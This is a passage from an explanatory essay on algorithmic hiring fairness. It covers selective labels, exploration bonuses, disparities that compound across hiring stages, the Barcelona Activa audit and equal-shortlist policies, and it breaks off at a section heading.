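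In the same working paper, Bohren and colleagues ruled out that explanation with a more artificial experiment. They had 100 people count zeros in tables and randomly assigned each to group a or group b. Another 300 people, the recommenders, guessed how many tables each worker had completed and earned $2 if a randomly chosen guess was right. They based their guesses on a noisy score that was, on average, one point too high for group a and one point too low for group b. All the recommenders knew exactly how the bias worked, but only some could see which group a worker was in.

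Recommenders who couldn't see which group a worker belonged to rated workers in group b 0.85 points below equally productive workers in group a. Those who could see it still rated them 0.46 points lower, so seeing the group removed a little less than half of the gap.

After this partial correction, group a's workers were still getting better ratings for the same work. But a paired test would misleadingly suggest discrimination against group a, because the informed recommenders favoured group b by 0.66 points among workers with the same score.

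Another 400 people, the evaluators, saw only the guesses of recommenders who hadn't known the workers' groups. The gap was 0.95 points when the evaluators didn't know a worker's group and 1.04 when they did, so knowing the group didn't narrow it. Bohren and colleagues suggest that people tend to credit results to the person and underrate circumstances, known as outcome bias. The evaluators may also have wrongly assumed that the recommenders had already made the correction.

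Software doesn't have these habits and could apply a known correction exactly. But outside a laboratory, nobody knows how biased a given applicant's record is. Adding points according to group would also be direct discrimination and would conflict with Title VII's ban on separate cut-offs.

### Changing what counts as a qualification

An employer can avoid both difficulties by changing what it asks of every applicant. In the simplest case, Duke Power's, the requirement had nothing to do with the job, and the company lost no useful information by dropping it. A developer could do the same in screening software by removing inputs such as salary history, or by leaving recommendation letters out of the score. In the experiment on letters, leaving them out would have removed the part of the gap that came from their wording.

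Employers can sometimes replace a biased measure with a better one. Bohren and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mocanu of subjective tests that had been designed to screen men and that put women at a disadvantage. Changing the tests or replacing them with more objective ones reduced the disparity.

Work experience is harder to drop, because it probably does teach people something. The remedy that follows from the two-round experiment is to change hiring for the first job. In the reconstruction with eight openings, if employers gave Black applicants first jobs at the same rate as white applicants, the gap in the second round would fall from 19.7 points to 10.6, even if the second employers behaved the same way. The second employers can't make this change themselves, and, as with Hu and Chen's rule, the first employers get little of the benefit.

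The right remedy also depends on whether skills are missing. Bohren and colleagues point out that if a gap comes only from employers' preferences or beliefs about a group, standard models predict that it will return once a quota ends. If a group has had less access to training, a quota can encourage others to train its members. They cite De Sousa and Niederle's study of French chess, where requiring a minimum number of women on each team improved the performance of female players throughout France but not in other countries.

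Auditors could also run an iterated audit on the software. Scoring thousands of invented résumés costs little and wastes no recruiter's time, so adding a set C to a paired test like Gao and colleagues' would be technically easy. But the auditor would need data on how the careers of equally qualified people diverge. Someone would also have to choose the reference qualification, which is much the same problem as choosing Dwork and colleagues' public measure of distance between applicants. If employers chose it, they could pick the finished application and report no systemic discrimination.

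A company also needs evidence to decide which requirements to drop. To learn whether a diploma matters, it has to compare the performance of people with and without one, but a company that has always required diplomas has hired nobody without one.

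## Screening models that learn only from the people they select

Like a diploma rule, screening software can leave a gap in an employer's records, because the employer sees how applicants perform only if it selects them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as whether someone passed an interview, and rejected applicants have no label.

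An employer trains a model on people it has already selected, uses it to score new applicants, picks the highest scorers and adds their results to the data for the next version. If the model underrates a group of applicants, the employer picks few of them, so the next version has little new evidence to correct the mistake.

### How a wrong estimate survives

Suppose half of applicants would succeed in a job, whether or not they have the usual degree. The employer's records cover 200 people with the degree, of whom 100 succeeded, and five without it, of whom one succeeded. Chance alone would produce one success or fewer among five people 19% of the time. A model trained on these records estimates a 50% chance of success for people with the degree and 20% for people without it. If the employer selects only applicants with an estimate of at least 40%, it never selects another person without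 the degree, so after ten years of retraining its records for that group still show one success in five.

An overestimate corrects itself. If four of the five had succeeded, the employer would select every applicant without the degree, and the estimate would fall from 80% towards 50% as the results came in. So even when overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, only the underestimates last. They mostly affect uncommon kinds of applicant, because small samples produce larger errors. With 50 people on record instead of five, the chance of an estimate below 40% would be 6%.

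### Why checks on the selected people miss it

Now suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and more members of group B lack the degree.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the degree | 90 | 50 |
| Applicants without it | 10 | 50 |
| Applicants who would succeed | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 90 | 50 |
| Selected and successful | 45 | 25 |
| Success rate of those selected | 50% | 50% |
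| Share of capable applicants selected | 90% | 50% |

An accuracy check compares the model's predictions with the results. The model predicted that half of the selected people in each group would succeed, and half of them did. The employer can't calculate the last row, because it doesn't know that 25 of the 50 people it rejected from group B would have succeeded.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a fairness gap measured only among accepted people can be zero when the true gap is not. One criterion they studied, equality of opportunity, requires a decision-maker to accept the same share of each group's capable applicants. Measured only among accepted people, that share is 100% for every group by definition, so the check always passes.

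The employer could fill in the missing results with the model's predictions, but this brings the original error back. The model would predict success for 20% of the rejected applicants, so the employer would count 47 capable people in group A and 35 in group B, when there are really 50 in each. Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for this distortion:

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + (r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B)$$

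Here $\Delta$ is the true gap between the groups' shares of capable applicants and $\tilde\Delta$ is the gap the employer calculates. For each group, $r$ is the rejection rate and $\epsilon$ is the average prediction error for rejected people. In the example, the true gap is zero and the calculated gap is $0.1 \times (-0.3) - 0.5 \times (-0.3) = 0.12$.

The impact ratio doesn't depend on labels. Here it is 50/90, or 0.56, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the employer could defend its hiring rule by pointing to its records, in which people without the degree rarely succeed. If both groups had the same mix of backgrounds, the ratio would be 1.00 and the model would be just as wrong. The model passes the paired test in either case because it ignores group membership.

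### Selecting some people in order to learn

The employer can escape this trap by exploring, which means selecting some candidates partly because the model is uncertain about them and would learn from the result. A common method, the upper confidence bound, scores each candidate near the top of the range that the evidence allows. In the example, this adds 35 percentage points to the estimate for people without the degree and 7 points for people with it. The scores become 55% and 57%, so both groups clear the 40% bar.

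If half of the newly selected people succeed, the estimate for applicants without the degree rises to its correct level. If only a fifth succeed, the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, and the employer stops after selecting about 11 more of these applicants.

Li, Raymond and Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) tested this method on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in business and data analysis, and all required a bachelor's degree. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

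### Three algorithms

Li and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether an applicant would get and accept an offer if interviewed. They trained their models on the 2,617 applicants the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They avoided two common shortcuts, imitating recruiters' choices and counting every rejected applicant as a failure, which both treat a recruiter's decision as a fact about the applicant's quality.

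They then ran the algorithms on 39,947 later applications, in rounds of 100, and had each one pick as many people as the recruiters had actually interviewed. The fixed model never changes after its first training. The updated model retrains after each round on the results of its own picks. The bonus model also retrains, but adds a reward for uncertainty to each score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{E}[Y \mid x] + \alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})'\,V^{-1}\,(x-\bar{x})}$$

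The first term is the estimated chance that the company would hire an applicant with characteristics $x$ after an interview, and the fixed and updated models use only this term. The second term is the bonus, which grows with the distance between the applicant and the average person in the training data, $\bar{x}$. The matrix $V$ records how much each characteristic varies in that data, so the bonus is largest for applicants with characteristics the model has rarely seen. Li and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ at 1.96.

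Suppose the data cover 1,000 people and a single yes-or-no characteristic. If 50 people have it, the bonus is 0.27 for applicants who have it and 0.01 for those who don't. If 500 people have it, everyone's bonus is 0.06.

### Estimating results for people whom nobody interviewed

Selective labels also make these algorithms hard to evaluate, because the algorithms pick many people the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues approached the problem in three ways.

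They began with the people the company did interview, comparing each algorithm's ranking with that of a model that imitated the recruiters. Among people in the top half of only one of the two rankings, the company had hired about 17% of those picked by the updated model or the bonus model, and 6% or 7% of those picked by the imitation model.

To cover all applicants, they reweighted the results of the people interviewed:

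$$E[Y \mid \text{picked by the algorithm}] = E\!\left[\frac{m(x)}{p(x)}\,Y \;\Big|\; \text{interviewed}\right]$$

Here $m(x)$ is 1 if the algorithm would pick someone with characteristics $x$ and 0 if it wouldn't, and $p(x)$ is the chance that a recruiter would interview that person. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with the same characteristics and the algorithm would pick them all, the one known result counts 20 times. This works only if recruiters saw nothing useful that is missing from the data. That is plausible here because they never met the applicants and worked from standardised forms.

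Li and colleagues tested that assumption using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at judging talent, the strict ones should have picked better people, but the applicants they picked were no more likely to get hired.

The same random assignment of applicants to recruiters can be used to study borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. The company hired 8.5% of borderline applicants with high scores from the bonus model and 6.3% of those with low scores. Of the high scorers, 9.8% were Black or Hispanic, compared with 6.9% of the low scorers. Both differences are within the margin of error, so this comparison adds little support.

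### What the algorithms picked

The published article reports on the updated and bonus models. A draft from February 2021 also covers the fixed model.

| | Black and Hispanic share of picks, 2021 draft | Share of picks hired, 2021 draft | Black and Hispanic share of picks, published | Share of picks hired, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Fixed model | 2% | 24% | | |
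| Updated model | 5% | 35% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Bonus model | 24% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |

All three algorithms did far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. Based on the published figures, 100 hires would take about 1,000 interviews if the recruiters chose the candidates, 370 if the bonus model did and 310 if the updated model did. In Li and colleagues' draft, retraining alone raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants only from 2% to 5%, still half the recruiters' share.

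A four-fifths check would flag every method in the published article. When Black and Hispanic applicants are treated as one group, their impact ratio compared with white applicants is about 0.60 for the recruiters and 0.22 for the updated model. Under the bonus model, Black and Hispanic applicants have the highest selection rate, and the impact ratio for Asian applicants is 0.40. The check can't show whether any of these gaps comes from a lack of data.

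### Why the bonus changes a group's share

The bonus formula contains no target for any group. It rewards unfamiliar characteristics, including unusual degrees and work histories, which were more common among Black and Hispanic applicants in this company's data. Their bonuses were only slightly larger on average, but the company interviewed fewer than 6% of applicants, so a small difference in scores can greatly change who gets an interview.

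Race was one of the characteristics the model used. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell from 24% to 14%, still above their share of the recruiters' picks. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Asian applicants were the majority, so being Asian had lowered their bonuses. Without race in the model, their varied schools and work histories made them look unusual.

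The version that uses race fails a paired test, and the 2021 draft calls this use of race a legal grey area. The version without race passes, but an employer can't rely on it to help a particular group, because the result depends on which applicants happen to be unusual in the employer's data.

### Doubts about the evidence

Li and colleagues measure an applicant's quality by whether the company hired them, which depends on its interviewers' judgement. Exploratory interviews give the model data it lacks, but they can't correct biased labels. If interviewers turn down capable Black applicants, each rejection after an exploratory interview adds a failure to the data, and the model becomes more certain of a wrong estimate.

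The company had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. Among the hired workers with ratings, those whom recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get the top rating. The algorithms' scores were weakly, and mostly positively, linked to ratings and promotions. These samples are too small to establish that the algorithms found better workers.

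The researchers also worked from old records, so they could retrain a model only on people whom both the model and the recruiters had picked. A live system would get results for everyone it picked, so its uncertainty would shrink sooner. The bonuses in the study therefore probably stayed too large, and the 24% share may be higher than the bonus model would produce after its first months in use.

Neither model visibly improved during the 16 months. To see how they might learn, Li and colleagues simulated a year in which the quality of Black applicants rose steadily until the company would hire all of them. The bonus model adjusted much sooner than the updated model, which rarely picked Black applicants and so had little data reflecting the change.

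Li and colleagues also tried a quota, which required the updated model's picks to match the racial mix of each round of applicants. About 10% of those picks would have been hired, compared with 27% for the bonus model. They explain that a quota forces the firm to pick people from a group when its applicants in that round are weak, and limits how many it can pick when they are strong. That explanation seems incomplete, because the quota changed the race of roughly one pick in six. Even if the company had hired none of those people, the rate would have fallen only from 32% to about 27%, assuming the other picks stayed as good. Noise in the reweighted estimates may account for some of the difference.

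### When a whole labour market stops learning

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows how this problem can affect an entire market. In its model, firms hire one after another, and each can see the characteristics, group and actual skill of everyone hired before. Applicants belong to two equally skilled groups, and no firm is prejudiced. But firms must learn from past hires how applicants' characteristics relate to skill, separately for each group.

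If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, firms underrate minority candidates. When each firm sees one candidate from each group, this error gets corrected, because the majority candidate sometimes looks even worse, so the firm hires the minority candidate and everyone learns from the result. When there are many majority candidates, one of them nearly always looks better than the minority candidate. Komiyama and Noda prove that in a sequence of 1,000 firms, ten majority candidates for each minority candidate are enough to create a lasting risk that nobody hires from the minority again. No firm has a reason to test its low estimate by hiring a minority candidate, since it would bear the loss from a bad hire while later firms got most of the benefit.

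Their remedy is a subsidy for hiring people the market knows little about. The payment equals the difference between the most optimistic plausible estimate of a candidate's skill and the best estimate, so it works like the bonus in Li and colleagues' model. The total subsidy grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, so quadrupling the firms roughly doubles it. A hybrid version stops paying once the uncertainty falls below a threshold, and its total cost barely grows with the number of firms. By then firms know enough for the ordinary variety among applicants to keep them learning.

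Komiyama and Noda also consider the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule helps if interviews reveal enough to overcome a low estimate of a candidate's skill. But a permanent rule can take an interview away from a stronger majority candidate. In their simulations, with ten majority and two minority candidates per vacancy, following the rule for 100 vacancies and then dropping it led to better and fairer hiring.

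Like Hu and Chen's rule, these measures are temporary, but in this model workers' skills never change and the measures only give firms better information. Komiyama and Noda note that the inequality would be worse if workers chose how much to train, as they do in Coate and Loury's model.

The trap also depends on firms judging each group separately. Because the groups in the model are identical, a firm using a single group-blind formula would learn about minority applicants from majority hires and avoid the problem. Komiyama and Noda use separate formulas because the same reference letter or exam score can mean different things for different groups. They admit that assuming identical groups is unrealistic.

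Some markets may learn without a subsidy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cites results in which a little randomness, or a little variety among people, provides enough exploration. Employers with different algorithms also explore without intending to, since they make different choices. The paper raises the possibility that competition has a similar effect, because two firms can't hire the same person. Komiyama and Noda's model can't be used to test this, since its firms never compete for a candidate.

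### Learning when decisions change people

In both studies, an employer's decisions affect what it knows but not how capable people are. Valdrighi and colleagues combine selective labels with a population that responds to decisions. Their algorithm uses reinforcement learning, which improves a decision rule by trial and error. It maximizes reward, subject to two penalties. The first is for a gap between groups, which the algorithm estimates by predicting the missing outcomes. The second is for a large difference between the kinds of people it accepts and the kinds it rejects. This leads it to keep accepting some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, which keeps its predictions about rejected people reliable.

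They tested the algorithm in three simulations based on real data, none of them about hiring. The lending simulation follows Liu and colleagues' model of credit scores. In the bail simulation, a defendant who reoffends gets a longer record. In the third, a place on a preparatory course raises a student's chance of passing Brazil's national school exam. Each decision-maker started with 1,000 units of resources. The table shows the average gap between groups, followed by the average resources.

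| | Reward only | Fairness method that sees all outcomes | Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38; 1,625 | 0.05; 1,157 | 0.03; 1,246 |
| Bail | 0.09; 999 | 0.08; 920 | 0.05; 991 |
| Course admission | 0.15; 1,220 | 0.12; 1,069 | 0.12; 1,132 |

Their algorithm was at least as fair as a method that had data on the outcomes of rejected people. In the lending test, three existing fairness methods that measured the gap only among accepted applicants ended with gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, about as large as when fairness was ignored.

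Fairness reduced the lender's average gain over its starting resources from 625 to 246. In course admissions, no method reached the target gap of 0.05, because students' circumstances affected their results more than the admission decisions did.

The simulated people also follow simple rules that the researchers wrote, and nobody knows the equivalent rules for careers. The algorithm trained on 500,000 decisions, and the company Li and colleagues studied would need about 17 years to receive that many applications. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a system just to let it learn may not be feasible where the stakes are high, and suggest adapting their method to historical data.

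### Groups that the data already describe well

A bonus for uncertainty does little for a group that the screening model already assesses accurately. In Hu and Chen's model, fewer members of group B qualify because acquiring skills is harder for them. An employer with thousands of records on group B would correctly estimate its members' chances of being qualified, so their bonuses would be close to zero.

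Li and colleagues say that gains in diversity from exploration won't last if minority applicants really are weaker. When they simulated a fall in the quality of Black or Hispanic applicants, the bonus model cut the number it selected to a few, which it kept so that it could continue learning about the group. An employer that wants only the strongest candidates would welcome this. But if a group's skills are weaker because earlier employers shut it out, the model would continue to exclude it on the basis of accurate data.

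An auditor could help tell the two situations apart by reporting the impact ratios together with the number of past results the model has for each kind of applicant. A low selection rate calls for exploration if it is based on five results, but if it is based on 5,000, the auditor should ask whether the labels are biased and why the applicants' skills differ.

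## Disparities that build up across the stages of hiring

Most applicants have to pass several stages to get a job, and a gap small enough to pass a fairness check at each stage can be large by the end. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company with three hiring stages. Half of the men who reach each stage pass it, compared with 42.5% of the women.

| | Men remaining | Women remaining | Impact ratio of this stage | Impact ratio so far |
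|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Résumé screen | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Online assessment | 250 | 181 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Interview | 125 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Each stage would pass an audit on its own, but the overall ratio fails because it is the product of the stage ratios. To guarantee an overall ratio of 0.8, each stage needs a ratio of at least 0.89 if there are two stages, 0.93 if there are three and 0.97 if there are seven. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, proved that exact parity at every stage produces parity at the end. The overall disparity comes from the shortfall that a rule like four-fifths allows at each stage.

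The "bottom line" test that US agencies use would detect this gap only if someone had the records from every stage. An advertising platform, a software vendor and an employer may each hold part of them.

Gaps can narrow from one stage to the next. If a résumé screen holds women to a higher standard than men, the women who get through are stronger on average, and a fair interviewer will pass a higher share of them than of the men. An impact ratio above 1 for women at the interview can therefore be a sign of unfairness at the screen.

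### When fair stages make a fair process

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, studied equality of opportunity, which compares how capable applicants from each group fare. For a process with an interview stage and a hiring stage,

$$P(\text{hired} \mid \text{capable}) = P(\text{interviewed} \mid \text{capable}) \times P(\text{hired} \mid \text{interviewed, capable})$$

If capable women get interviews at 90% of the rate for capable men, and those interviewed get jobs at 90% of the men's rate, capable women end up with 81% of the men's chance of being hired.

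Preferences multiply in the same way. In Bower and colleagues' example, 90 people from a majority group and 10 from a minority apply to a company, which interviews 20 and hires two. The same proportion of each group is qualified.

| Preference for the minority | Interviewed: majority, minority | Expected hires: majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the chance of an interview | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
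| Triple the chance of a job after the interview | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Triple the chance of an interview, a third of the chance of a job | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |

A preference has the same expected effect at either stage, and an opposite bias at the other stage can cancel it. Bower and colleagues suggest the public may more readily accept a preference at the interview stage.

This arithmetic holds only if both stages define a capable applicant the same way, and in practice they often don't. Suppose 100 applicants from each of groups A and B could do a job, but only 60 in B have a résumé that meets the screening standard, compared with 90 in A, because fewer people in B got advice on writing one. The company interviews everyone who meets the standard and hires every capable person it interviews. Each stage is fair by its own definition, yet 90% of A's capable applicants get jobs and only 60%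 of B's do.

A later stage can't always correct a disparity created by an earlier one. If a company interviews only one or two people from a minority group, it can hire at most those one or two.

### Fair rules that interfere with each other

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that rules can each satisfy individual fairness and still treat similar people very differently when used together. In one of their examples, advertisers compete to show someone an advert, which happens before hiring begins.

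Suppose two women are equally suited to a job, and the employer bids half the time to show each of them its advert. A seller of household goods bids 80% of the time for the woman who is more likely to buy and 20% of the time for the other, and it outbids the employer whenever both bid. Each advertiser gives the same chance to people who are alike for its own purposes. But the woman the seller wants more sees the job advert 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), while the other sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5).

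Checking for parity between men and women may not solve this. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that notices its job advert is reaching too few women and raises its bids for all of them. If a seller still bids more than the employer to reach new mothers, the higher bids mostly get the advert shown to other women. The employer reaches parity between the sexes while new mothers still don't see the advert, and it may have no data on who is a parent.

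A platform could avoid the conflict by choosing an advertiser at random for each person and then applying only that advertiser's rule. If it chose each advertiser half the time, both women would see the job advert 25% of the time. However, the platform would show fewer adverts in total.

Several fair decisions about the same kind of job can also widen a gap before closing it. Suppose one applicant has a 30% chance of an offer from each employer and another has a 20% chance. If each applies to five employers that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 83% and 67%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 16. After 20 applications, both have at least about a 99% chance.

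How a person fares at one stage of hiring can depend on who else reached it. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives an abstract example that is easy to apply to hiring. A recruiter divides equally qualified applicants into three possible shortlists and picks one at random, so everyone has a one-in-three chance of being on the chosen list. The manager would offer jobs to everybody on list 1 and nobody on list 2 or list 3. The recruiter treats all applicants alike and the manager treats everyone on a given list alike, but only people on list 1 could get a job.

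This can happen with good intentions. A company might always put minority employees on teams with a more experienced mentor, then promote the best performer on each team, who would usually be the mentor. Auditing the whole process would reveal the unfairness but wouldn't show the company how to design any single stage. The paper proposes giving similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of group, based on a description of the decisions that might come later. Later managers could then change their methods without anyone redesigning the earlier stage, as long as the new methods still fit that description.

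An employer could instead ignore the intermediate stages and require parity only among the people it finally selects. Emelianov and colleagues compared this with requiring parity at every stage, using three standard datasets. They measured precision, the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices. Requiring parity only at the end raised precision by a factor of up to 1.6, because the decision-maker could correct an imbalance later, when it had more information. (They call this a 60% loss from stage-by-stage parity, but a ratio of 1.6 is a loss of 38%.) However, requiring parity only at the end also made some intermediate stages very unequal. Hiding group membership at the first stage reduced that inequality, while revealing it there reduced the precision lost to stage-by-stage parity.

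Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts of a system separately can't reliably show whether the whole is fair. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends that auditors look for where in the process a disparity enters, starting by checking whether the software loses information when it reads résumés in different styles or languages.

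### The audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell carried out an audit of this kind on Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches job seekers with vacancies. The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
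2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and makes a decision.

The agency keeps no record of the search terms, the profiles that TalentClue left out, or analysts' reasons for rejecting candidates. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody records when they do. The vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditors how its matching works.

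Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference isn't statistically significant and implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The pattern is different in the shortlists.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Pays €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
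| Pays over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in the lowest-paid and part-time jobs, and worse in other jobs. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27% of the candidates matched to vacancies but under 15% of those shortlisted. The vacancies women were matched to had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average than those men were matched to, and the gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors.

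The gap between men and women also varied with age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. Galdón-Clavell says the gap widens with age, but the increase isn't steady, with impact ratios of 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77 from the youngest group to the oldest.

The hiring figures are consistent with these gaps, because women could have done better than men when employers made their decisions. The audit can't show whether they did, since the agency doesn't systematically collect those decisions. The 49.8% figure therefore probably comes from incomplete records.

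Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose which candidates to match with each vacancy. But the data don't include qualifications, skills or experience, so they can't show whether analysts treated equally qualified women and men differently. Sex is missing from 24% of the records and country of origin from 14.5%.

The records include no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them while preparing the dataset. Galdón-Clavell also couldn't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, so the audit shows where gaps appear but not which of these caused them.

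### What an audit would have found in 2017 and in 2022

The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, though nobody documented any change to the software or any deliberate attempt to fix the gap. An audit of a single year would have found a serious problem in 2017 or a minor one in 2022, without showing which way the gap was moving.

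The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. If men and women were roughly equal in number, these figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.69 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022. Of the two years, the agency's shortlists would have passed a four-fifths check only in 2022. But even if the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would have halved to about 3.3 points because analysts were shortlisting fewer people. The falling rate could therefore account for well over half of the apparent improvement.

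Galdón-Clavell says an audit like New York's would have found no discrimination, because hires were close to parity. This claim seems too strong, because New York's formula applies to the step where the tool is used. An auditor who applied it to shortlisting in 2017 would probably have reported a ratio below 0.8.

### Continuous evaluation

Galdón-Clavell proposes continuous evaluation, in which the organisation using a hiring system tracks each group's progress through each stage while the system is running. It would set thresholds in advance for gaps between groups, and crossing one would trigger a review. Outside firms could run the monitoring. Independent audits would continue, and auditors would have years of records to work from.

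The organisation has to be involved because it holds most of the data. The EU's AI Act puts the duty to monitor on the provider, but a vendor like TalentClue may not know whom an analyst shortlisted or an employer hired, and Barcelona Activa doesn't know how the platform ranks people. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies refuse to buy systems unless the vendor provides enough documentation and data for an independent assessment. She also wants agencies to record analysts' search terms and let analysts challenge requirements that might exclude people unnecessarily.

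Monitoring also produces false alarms. An agency that compared ten groups at seven stages every month would make 70 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce three or four apparent disparities a month. The agency could reduce false alarms by acting only on gaps that persist for several months, but it would then react more slowly.

Continuous evaluation would detect the compounding in the three-stage example if the company tracked the ratio from application to hire as well as the ratio at each stage. To detect gaps that arose before people applied, the company would also have to compare its applicants with the local workforce, as Galdón-Clavell did for age.

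### Why equal shortlists may not lead to equal hires

Some companies try to correct an imbalance partway through hiring by shortlisting equal numbers of men and women. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) found that this can have little effect on who gets hired, even if the hiring manager is unbiased. The effect depends on how closely the manager's judgement agrees with the algorithm's.

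Suppose 70 men and 30 women with the same range of ability apply for five jobs. An algorithm that took the top 20 would shortlist 14 men and six women on average. An equal shortlist would have the ten highest-ranked men and the ten highest-ranked women. If the hiring manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, the five best applicants are on either list, and on average 1.5 of them are women. The women added to make the list equal all rank below the people the manager hires. If the manager's ranking has nothing to do with the algorithm's, everyone on the equal shortlist has the same chance, and on average 2.5 of the five hires are women.

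In Parasurama and Ipeirotis's model, each applicant has a true quality, a score from the algorithm and a score from the manager, which follow the same joint bell curve for men and women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis proved that women's share of hires under an equal shortlist falls as $\theta$, the correlation between the two scores, rises. Over much of its range, a higher $\theta$ also lowers the average quality of hires if each score's accuracy stays the same, because a second opinion adds less when it relies on the same information. Also, if the algorithm predicts the manager's judgement less well for women than for men, the women it picks suit the manager less, and fewer of them get hired.

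To estimate $\theta$, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology firms. They trained one language model to predict recruiters' screening decisions from résumés and job descriptions, and another to predict managers' decisions at the first interview. The correlation between the two predicted scores averaged 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because résumés show technical skills more clearly.

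They then put these estimates into the model to simulate equal shortlists for jobs where most applicants were men.

| Type of job | Women's share of applicants | Women's share of shortlist | Women's share of finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Customer service | 38% | 50% | 47% |

The equal shortlist closes about half the gap to parity overall and nearly half in engineering, where the 13-point gain is the largest of any category. But Parasurama and Ipeirotis call the improvement modest and single out engineering as a weak case.

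These percentages come from simulations, and the true effect may be larger. The model of managers' decisions was trained only on résumés and job descriptions, whereas real managers also learn about candidates from interviews. Their decisions therefore probably agree with the algorithm less than the estimate suggests.

Checks on individual stages give contradictory results here. Across all jobs, the impact ratio is 0.45 for men at the shortlist stage, 0.69 for women at the manager's stage, and 0.65 for men over both stages. Anyone who checked only the manager's stage might accuse the manager of bias against women, although the simulated manager applies the same standard to everyone. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that this misreading could undermine trust in the policy.

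### Shortlists that complement the manager

As a remedy, Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose choosing candidates the manager would be likely to overlook but would still find competitive. Their algorithm predicts how the manager would score each applicant. It then shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, while keeping the two groups' predicted manager scores as close as possible.

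In simulated hiring, this method led to more women among the final hires than any of six alternatives, with little loss of quality. Requiring the shortlist to match the gender mix of the applicant pool lowered women's share, because recruiters at these firms had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men. Equalising error rates had little effect, since the models were about equally accurate for both sexes.

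The result also matters for how employers train screening software. A model trained on managers' past decisions will match those decisions as closely as possible, which is the worst case for an equal shortlist. Training it on job performance avoids this, but performance data are scarcer.

The firms' records contained no performance data, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated the quality of hires. They also assumed that managers wouldn't change their behaviour. In practice, managers may reject a tool that disagrees with them, or think less of women they believe were shortlisted because of a quota. The legality of shortlist policies is also uncertain. Parasurama and Ipeirotis contrast them with hiring quotas, which US law prohibits, but setting different thresholds for men and women on an algorithm's score resembles the separate test cut-offs that Title VII bans.

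### When the Rooney Rule improves a shortlist

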